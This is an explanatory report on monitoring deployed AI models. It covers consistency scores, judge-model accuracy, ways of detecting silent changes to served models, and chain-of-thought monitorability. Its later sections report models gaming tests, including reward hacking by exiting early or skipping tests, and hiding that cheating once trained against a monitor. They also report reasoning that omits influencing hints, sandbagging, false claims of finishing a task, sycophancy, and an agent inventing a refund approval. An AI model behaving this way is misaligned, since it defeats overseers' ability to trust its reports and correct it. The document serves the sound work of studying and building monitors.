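C₄ can catch contradictions between answers to different wordings of a question, which repeated sampling misses. In Melegassi's invented example, four copies of a small Llama model have learned from contaminated data that Lyon is the capital of France. All four answer "Lyon", so the first three scores are above 0.95. Two of five rewordings produce "Lyon" and three produce "Paris", so C₄ is 0.4, below the example's alarm level of 0.6. But one rewording asks which city on the Seine has the Eiffel Tower, and a model could answer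 "Paris" to that and "Lyon" to the original without contradicting itself.

Like semantic entropy, C₄ cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Melegassi acknowledges.

Only someone who runs an open-weight model can compute all four scores. A customer of a closed model cannot compute C₃, and without token probabilities, C₂ becomes approximate and the main alarm depends only on C₁, which is based on timing. Rewording also takes a lot of computation. By one of Melegassi's estimates, measuring every second would take about twice the capacity of a graphics processor, so he recommends computing C₄ on every twentieth prompt. At that rate, C₄ can track the whole service but would miss most faults in individual sessions.

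### The draft's theorems and experiments

Melegassi calls many of his statements theorems, by which he means direct applications of established results. Several are unproven or false. The most important of these for AI is his claim that when all copies share a false belief, C₄ will be low while the other scores stay at 1. His proof assumes that such a belief changes under rewording, which is what he needs to prove. He also claims that W₂ becomes an older measure of the difference between distributions when all tokens have the same position in the space. But W₂ is then 0, because every distance is 0.

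A third claim, that the network and AI readings must be linked if each looks normal but their combination does not, fails in the draft itself. Melegassi's proof breaks off partway through with "WAIT, this does not hold", because two unrelated readings just under their separate limits of 7.81 can add up to more than the joint limit of 12.59. He replaces the claim with a weaker one. He conjectures but does not prove that network conditions and AI behaviour are linked in real services, that a formula can predict how much the AI's answers will degrade when traffic is rerouted, and that a strong enough link makes the combined system chaotic.

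The draft also reports three experiments on real data, two of them on internet routing alone. The third used 200 calls to a small Qwen model, with ten ordinary prompts and ten meant to provoke fabricated answers. Average C₂, C₃ and C₄ were all 1.00 on the ordinary prompts and 0.41, 0.26 and 0.35 on the others, and each measure separated the two groups perfectly. Melegassi presents this as evidence that "coherent fabrication" can be detected, but what he detected is closer to the arbitrary errors that semantic entropy already finds. His definition of "coherent but false" requires the copies to agree, and a C₂ of 0.41 means they did not. He also notes that one model and one kind of prompt cannot support a general claim.

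The companion draft, Melegassi's *Real-World Measurement of the Infrastructure-Cognitive Coupling Matrix R_cross* (2026), tests the conjectured link between the network and the AI model's state on 100 requests to a commercial service. The service did not provide token probabilities, so he used answer length and its deviation from the average as stand-ins for the model's state. Delay correlated with length at 0.45, or 0.34 within a single model. The obvious explanation is that longer answers take longer to write. The other three correlations were not statistically significant. He counts the link as non-trivial if the square root of the sum of the four squared correlations exceeds 0.05. With 100 requests, unrelated data would typically give about 0.2.

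A deployer can still use rewording as a test, by rewording a sample of questions and comparing the answers, without adopting the rest of the framework.

### How well judge models find faults in reasoning

Splunk's score and the model-based reviewers that developers run on their own systems both depend on whether a language model can recognise bad reasoning. The evidence that models can do this is mixed, and it is better for narrow questions than for broad ones.

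*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, decide whether solutions met 664 specific criteria. It agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.76, which implies that two raters guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 55% of the time. When the model and the annotators both identified the step a criterion concerned, their choices matched in 80.7% of cases. The annotators were two of the paper's authors.

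A much smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did about as well at classifying how one step relates to another, for instance as an inference or a repetition. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it matched the combined verdict of a three-member panel, which included a Claude model, on 85.3% of 95 pairs, with a kappa of 0.82. The test left out long reasoning, where deployers most need help.

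Finding errors is harder. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three frontier models as judges of solutions from PRM800K, a public collection of mathematical reasoning with human labels on the steps. The judges often noticed that a solution contained an error but struggled to locate it. They also gave high marks for completeness when substantial parts of the reasoning were missing. A judge with that weakness could easily overlook the missing step between the shop agent's "needs approval" and "approved".

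Fluent writing may also mislead judges. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared three text-reading judges with labels derived from a model's activations. Any two judges agreed on 77% to 82% of 300 cases, but their majority verdict matched the activation-based label in only 24%. The paper's explanation is that fabricated steps pass for real deliberation because they read fluently and coherently. Part of the gap arises because the judges labelled whole cases while the activation method counted individual steps, and the activation-based labels may themselves be wrong. Even so, judges can evidently agree for bad reasons, and asking for several verdicts, as Splunk's system can, would not remove an error they share. *TRACE* (2026) cites surveys that found judges sometimes prefer wordier text, so length may also sway a verdict.

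### Measuring the score before trusting it

Splunk publishes accuracy figures for its evaluator, but they come from an internal dataset that outsiders cannot check. It reports that, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the evaluator caught 79% of incoherent cases and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of coherent ones. More than half of the test cases were incoherent. If only 1% of a deployer's calls were incoherent, fewer than one in five flags would be correct at the same error rates.

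A deployer therefore needs to label a sample of its own traffic and measure both error rates. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning, shows how. The researchers refined their definitions on 12 examples, had two people independently label 100 pieces of reasoning, and kept most of the labelled data for a final test of the judge. The judge's kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 depending on the kind of behaviour, and they dropped two kinds on which it did even worse. The shop should likewise test contradictions, unsupported actions and broken instructions separately, because a single overall figure could hide a kind of fault that the judge almost always misses.

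Suppose the evaluator flags 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 calls in a month. Staff label random samples without seeing the scores, and find real faults in 60 of 200 flagged calls and 5 of 1,000 others. Scaled up to all calls, that is 600 faults caught and 490 missed, a detection rate of 55%. The other 1,400 flags are false, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Overall agreement with staff would be a misleading measure here, because the evaluator would agree with them on about 98% of all calls, while one that never flagged anything would agree on 98.9%.

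The estimate of missed faults is based on only five cases, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 79%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the flagged sample. If the shop labelled 5,000 unflagged calls and found faults at the same rate, the range would narrow to 45–65%. It would have to repeat the labelling whenever it changed the judge, the agent or the agent's instructions, since any of these could alter the error rates.

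## Detecting that a served model has changed

A deployer knows when it rewrites its own agent's instructions, but the company that serves the model can also make changes, often without notice. The deployer then has little evidence except the model's answers. Checking them can reveal that something has changed, sometimes for less than a dollar a year, but rarely reveals what changed or whether the new version is worse.

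### The prime-number test

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

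GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version did not reason as instructed and only gave an answer, nearly always that the number was not prime. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 narrowed from 33 points to 9. Most of the difference therefore came from whether the model wrote out its steps.

The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a list of primes, guessing this way gives the March version a nearly perfect score and the June version a score near zero. The March version often listed the divisors it needed to check, then declared the number prime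 without visibly dividing by any of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed and that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability. In their account, a model gets its abilities from an initial, very expensive round of training that developers don't repeat. Cheaper fine-tuning then often changes how the model responds to a particular prompt.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version and still found the drop. This only partly answers the objection, because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of these have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could classify 16,450 as composite just because it is even. The revised test shows that the March version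 used an easy skill that the June version did not use when asked in the same way, but it does not show that the June version had lost the skill. Zou himself told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The distinction is little help to a deployer whose prompts have stopped working. In the same study, the June GPT-4 scored worse at writing code partly because it put extra text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly thought it unfair to count that text against the model's programming ability, but software that ran the replies directly would still have crashed.

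### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Chen and colleagues knew that they were comparing two different versions. Deployers more often have to work out whether a model with an unchanged name still behaves as it did, and in 2025 even a developer struggled to do this with its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September:

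- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, on 29 August, made it much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The fault affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic gives no share of requests.
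- A change to how Claude picks tokens, made on 25 or 26 August, exposed a fault in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. The servers sometimes discarded the most likely token. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, again without giving a share.

Anthropic started to fix the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It removed the second on 2 September, after eight days, and the third on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3.

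User reports were inconclusive, partly because users' experiences differed so much. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had problems throughout a session while others noticed nothing. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not connect them with that day's traffic change.

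Anthropic's evaluations also missed the faults. The company says this happened because the tests were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which lets it pass a test despite the fault. The third fault was especially hard to diagnose, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the replies people were complaining about. Loosening those limits would make faults easier to find, but it would also reduce privacy for every customer whose conversations had no faults.

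Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy, and continuous quality tests on its production systems. It also said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The account is detailed and admits a good deal, but it is Anthropic's own, and testing outputs cannot establish a company's motives.

### The dispute over Claude Code

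Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that they reported very different symptoms depending on when they used it and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

Users said that Claude Code had become less intelligent. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. It notified users within the program about the change, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

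Users also called the agent forgetful and repetitive and said it chose odd tools. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, and the agent kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. A monitor should catch this kind of coherence fault, even though the model itself had not changed. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and believes it also explains complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly.

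Finally, on 16 April Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of testing had found no harm. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The main complaints were therefore justified. Willison (2026), a software developer, drew the same conclusion from Anthropic's explanation and blamed the software around the models. Anthropic denied that it intentionally degrades its models and reported that the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected. It confirmed the symptoms and thanked users who had posted specific, reproducible examples, but it did not assess any user's analysis of their own session logs.

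A user who had kept session logs could still test part of the explanation by counting repeated actions in sessions that had been idle for over an hour and in sessions that had not. If the explanation is right, the idle sessions should have clearly more repeated actions between 26 March and 10 April, and the difference should disappear after the fix. Simply comparing March with February would give much weaker evidence, because the user may also have moved on to harder work.

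At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. The tests promised in 2025 might not have helped, since a test sent straight to the API would have bypassed all three changes. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code. It also plans to test every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) on each model.

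### What a fixed daily test can detect

A deployer can run its own test through the same software its customers use. Suppose the online shop asks its agent the same 200 questions about returns every night and checks the replies against answers that staff have agreed on. In the first month, the agent always gets 170 right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time, so its average score is 180.

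Only the 20 unsteady questions make the score vary, so its standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 questions. If the shop drew 200 new questions each night, the standard deviation would be √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2, nearly twice as much.

The shop sets an alarm for any score of 173 or lower. Chance alone would produce such a score about once in two years. The table gives the chance of catching a change that makes the agent fail some questions it used to get right every time.

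| Questions newly failed | New average score | Alarm on a given night | Alarm within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 178 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 175 | 25% | 87% |
| 10 | 170 | 94% | Almost certain |

The test would catch a five-point fall overnight and a fall of two and a half points within days, but it would probably miss a one-point fall for weeks. It is even less sensitive to a fault that affects only some requests. If misrouting had hit 0.8% of the shop's questions, the score would have fallen by at most 1.4 a night, even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. If misrouting had hit 16% of questions and a quarter of the misrouted answers had been wrong, the score would have fallen by about 7, and the alarm would have sounded on a little over half of the nights.

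The shop could learn more from the same data by tracking individual questions. When the agent fails a question it has always answered correctly, the software can repeat that question ten times. A chance error will mostly disappear in the repeats, so continued wrong answers suggest a lasting change.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, *ChatLog* (2023) asked it fixed questions monthly and daily. Cost makes it hard to test many models regularly. DailyBench, a 2025 project, ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

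### Comparing two sets of replies

A tester can check whether two sets of replies come from the same model without knowing the right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to two sources and collects several replies from each. The tester might compare a company's version of an open-weight model with a trusted copy of the published weights, or compare one service's replies in January with its replies in June.

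The test measures whether replies resemble others from the same source more than they resemble replies from the other source. For sources P and Q, the distance is

D = average k(P, P′) + average k(Q, Q′) − 2 × average k(P, Q),

where k counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and the averages run over pairs of replies.

Suppose the shop's agent answers a question with either "yes" or "no", and says "yes" 90% of the time in January but 60% in June. Two January replies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two June replies with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A January reply and a June reply agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the model had not changed.

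Even when the two sources are the same, small samples rarely give a distance of exactly 0, so the tester has to know how large a distance chance could produce. One way to find out is to mix the two sets of replies, split them at random many times, and compute the distance for each split. If almost no random split gives a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, median power was 77.4% against models they had altered. The alterations included storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, and watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. Power was much lower for the smallest reduction in precision.

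They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's published weights as a completely different model. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

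A flagged service is different but not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy.

Passing the test does not prove much either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's. It cautions that a pass covers only the sampled questions and does not certify that a service is faithful. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and answer only those with the real model, or mix two models' answers at random, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

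### Tests that need one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that cuts the cost of detecting a change to about a thousandth. The method sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these probabilities slightly, even for a meaningless prompt.

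The probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request alongside others. The method therefore repeats the request and averages the logarithm of each candidate's probability. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of candidate tokens. If three candidates' averages move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.2. The tester then judges it against random splits, as in the test by Gao and colleagues.

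An hourly check at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 440 false alarms a year for each service. Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter rule, reporting a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over four months they followed 189 services from ten companies and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. There is no list of true changes to check these results against, and a rule this strict will miss small changes.

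The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero, so the model should always choose its most likely token. For most prompts, a small change in the weights then makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, rounding and server noise make the model sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of them stops appearing.

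Border inputs are found by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that return more than one answer. This turned up at least one border input on 78% of 131 services. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If two answers are equally likely, a prompt will return the same answer all three times by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts will do so only about 0.1% of the time.

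Both teams tested their methods on small open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The last row comes from the later study, which used a larger set of models, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | AUROC | Cost per year |
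|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | No | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing replies (Gao and colleagues) | No | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking token probabilities | Yes | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | No | 0.90 | $2.20 |

In a 23-day trial on 53 services, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public record of redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible word came too late to be a cheap signal. It may fail on the newest closed models for the same reason, unless the customer can switch reasoning off.

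All of these tests are best at detecting a change that affects every request. A provider could instead send one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case for open-weight models. The tester runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and computes how surprising each reply is to it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is how surprising token t was, Hₜ is how surprising the trusted copy's own choice would be on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance.

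Honest companies also serve the same model with different settings, which shift the scores of all their replies together. The method first adjusts for this by finding the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then compares the number of replies that still score above 3 with the number expected from an honest service. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports median power of 0.99 across 16 combinations of model and settings when a substitute model wrote a tenth of the replies, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. The test wrongly flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. Its power was zero in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. Even when that substitute wrote a quarter of the replies, the test caught it only 7% of the time.

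### Finding the cause

After a test raises an alarm, the deployer has to work out what changed. The shop can rule out a change in its customers first. Suppose its agent gets 98% of simple questions right and 80% of hard ones. If hard questions rise from a fifth to two fifths of all questions after Christmas, overall accuracy falls from 94.4% to 90.8% even though the agent hasn't changed. The score on the nightly test would stay the same, because its questions never change.

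A changed system prompt can alter every answer while the model stays the same. Grok on the social network X had three such incidents in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. To check for this, a tester can send the same questions through the product and directly to the API with a fixed system prompt. If only the product's answers have changed, the cause is in the software around the model, as it was with Claude Code in 2026.

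The reasoning budget is easier to track. The deployer can set the effort level instead of accepting the default, and it can watch for a sudden drop in reasoning length when it repeats the same test questions.

Faults in the serving software often affect only some requests, and they may appear on only one platform. In the 2025 misrouting, the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's cloud, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who ran the same test on all three would have had good reason to suspect the servers rather than the model.

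New weights usually change the answers to every request from a particular moment on, but a new version of the serving software can do the same. For an open-weight model, the deployer can compare the service with its own copy, which shows whether the two differ but not always why. The pattern of changes occasionally suggests a cause. On one service that Chauvin and colleagues followed, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably meant a superficial change in how the software converted numbers into text. For a closed model, usually only the provider can explain a change, and it may decline to. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

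## Whether written reasoning shows what the model is doing

Tests of a model's answers can show that its behaviour has changed, but seldom why. The chain of thought might explain the change, because it often lays out a plan before the model acts. A monitor can rely on this text only if it predicts what the model does. To check this, researchers create cases in which they already know what the model did, give a monitor the reasoning, and count how often the monitor is right.

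Much of the evidence comes from developers, because only they can read the raw reasoning of closed models whenever they like. OpenAI ran the most detailed tests, mainly on its own models.

### A weaker model monitors a stronger one

In a March 2025 OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a much more capable reasoning model during its training. The stronger model had to add features to small software projects, and it earned a reward when all of a project's automatic tests passed. It soon found ways to earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Two of these methods, ending the program before all the tests had run and causing the tests to be skipped, spread to nearly every training task.

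The researchers ran two versions of a GPT-4o monitor, one that received only the model's actions and outputs and one that also received its reasoning. Both tricks left a recognisable phrase in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple text search and check what each version had missed.

| What the monitor received | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall detection rate | Alerts confirmed by the text search |
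|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates the results for both versions, because GPT-4o checked for any kind of cheating and the text search detected only two kinds. The reasoning helped so much because the model often stated its plan outright. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as a typical phrase.

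The 95% figure applies only to two tricks so common that staff would have found them without the monitor. Staff noticed the first trick at the same time as the monitor detected it. Nobody knows how many rarer tricks there were, so Baker and colleagues can report only that staff have not found many that the monitor missed.

They then tested what happens when a developer trains a model against the monitor. They gave a less advanced model tasks in which it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. With no penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and its reasoning was so open about the cheating that GPT-4o caught nearly every case from the reasoning alone. In a second run, the researchers lowered the reward whenever the monitor raised an alert. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than before, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating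 that remained.

A model can avoid such a penalty by cheating less or by writing less about cheating, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to apply strong pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models. A developer that ignored this advice could see its alerts fall to almost zero and be unable to tell whether the cheating had stopped.

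### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the model's answer. Nobody can observe that cause directly, so experimenters introduce one. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should have included it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

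These results may differ from those of a monitor that catches 95% of reward hacks because the two tasks place different demands on the model. Copying a hinted answer takes no planning, while getting round a set of software tests usually takes several steps, which a model may have to write down to carry out. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative about misconduct that is difficult to carry out. The online shop's agent needed no plan to tell a customer that a manager had approved her refund, so its reasoning might never have mentioned the lie.

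In *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that developers should measure monitorability rather than faithfulness. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model cheated. A monitor can fail because the reasoning leaves out relevant information or because the monitor cannot follow the reasoning.

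Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring without being completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning omits a step, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

By OpenAI's definition, monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't process French. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model, although its score still depends on which monitor the researchers chose. OpenAI's definition is more useful in practice, because a result from an expensive monitor may not hold for the cheaper one a company can afford to run on all its traffic.

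### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). They are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. One adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
- Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of those solutions in its reasoning.
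- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks in which researchers can establish independently what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect that.

The basic score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the detection rate and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of sound cases that the monitor leaves alone. Suppose the shop tests a monitor on 1,000 sessions, and in 100 of them the agent invented an approval. The monitor flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing, and flipping a coin scores 0.25.

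The score stays the same if faults become rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But a deployer cannot use it to work out how many alerts will be true, because that depends on how common faults are.

Intervention evaluations need a different formula, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the answers that match it. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags that share of the matching answers:

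TPR = min(1, f/R), with R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁,

where f is the share of matching answers that it flags, and p₁ and p₀ are the rates of matching answers with and without the hint. The full score is

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀),

where TNR₁ is the share left unflagged among hinted runs that gave some other answer, and TNR₀ is the share left unflagged among runs with no hint. If the monitor flags 60% of the matching answers, its TPR is 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. With a TNR₁ of 0.90 and a TNR₀ of 0.98, the score is about 0.80.

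This overstates the monitor's performance. In the example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint accounts for about 94% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the matching answers misses more than a third of the influenced ones, yet its detection score is 0.85.

Process evaluations count only detections because they have no clear negative cases. A model that gives a wrong answer may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake. Guan and colleagues wrote separate test cases by hand to make sure their monitors did not simply agree every time.

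### Reasoning length, training and model size

Scores generally rose as models reasoned for longer. GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did much better when it saw only the reasoning than when it saw only the actions, and did best when it saw both. Guan and colleagues call monitorability "generally quite low" when the monitor has only actions or short reasoning. The shop's choice of reasoning setting therefore affects how well OpenAI can monitor the shop's agent, even though the shop never sees the raw reasoning.

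Some failures had little to do with length. In one evaluation, the model's tools did not work, and the misconduct was claiming to have finished the task. Monitors missed real cases of this, probably because such a lie, like the shop agent's false approval, takes no planning. Monitorability was also very low in a sycophancy evaluation, where the model judged who was wrong in real-life disputes and might have been adjusting its verdict to please the user.

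The suite provides little evidence about other developers' models. Guan and colleagues tested only three outside models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they needed the full reasoning, and the newer Claude and Gemini models return only summaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst on the evaluations that needed no tools. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own models.

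Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability during two large reinforcement-learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it might teach a model to compress its reasoning or leave parts out. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a noticeable fall midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely tracked the length of the reasoning. They acknowledge that two runs from one company cannot settle the question for larger runs.

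One apparent decline in a monitor's score, in an evaluation of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), later turned out to be noise. As training went on, the planted incentive to sandbag had almost no effect on the model. The researchers sampled each case 30 times with the incentive and 30 times without, and chance alone made some cases look affected. The monitor lost points for failing to find an influence that did not exist.

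Guan and colleagues now use 18 samples from each group to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and calculate the score from the other 12. The samples used to select a case no longer inflate its score. With this correction, the later part of the run has too few valid cases to report.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training differed in computing power by a factor of 100. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its computation can go unrecorded in the text. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend.

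A developer can also question a model after it has answered, for instance by asking whether a hint influenced its choice. The model's reasoning before it replied to such questions improved the monitor's results, especially when the original reasoning was short. The replies alone helped less. A deployer of a closed model can ask the same questions but gets only the reply and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

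### Readable reasoning can still be confused

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test that takes fewer resources and doesn't require staged misconduct. A judge model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains every important step needed to reach the answer.

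They scored five models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. A model is more likely to need its written reasoning on hard questions, and excluding wrong answers keeps a lack of ability from lowering the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, legibility for the open-weight model Qwen3 235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, so small differences between models may come from the judge.

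A high score on either scale does not mean that the reasoning is coherent. Emmons and colleagues state that legible reasoning may be confused or take wrong paths, as long as a person can follow it. Coverage does not measure contradictions either. In one of their sample cases, the reasoning correctly gives a triangle's longest side as 5, then uses a nonsensical "law of triangles" to get 2.92, and ends with the answer 5. It receives full marks on both scales. The judge also noted that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes argued for one solution and returned another without explanation, yet its average coverage was 97.9%.

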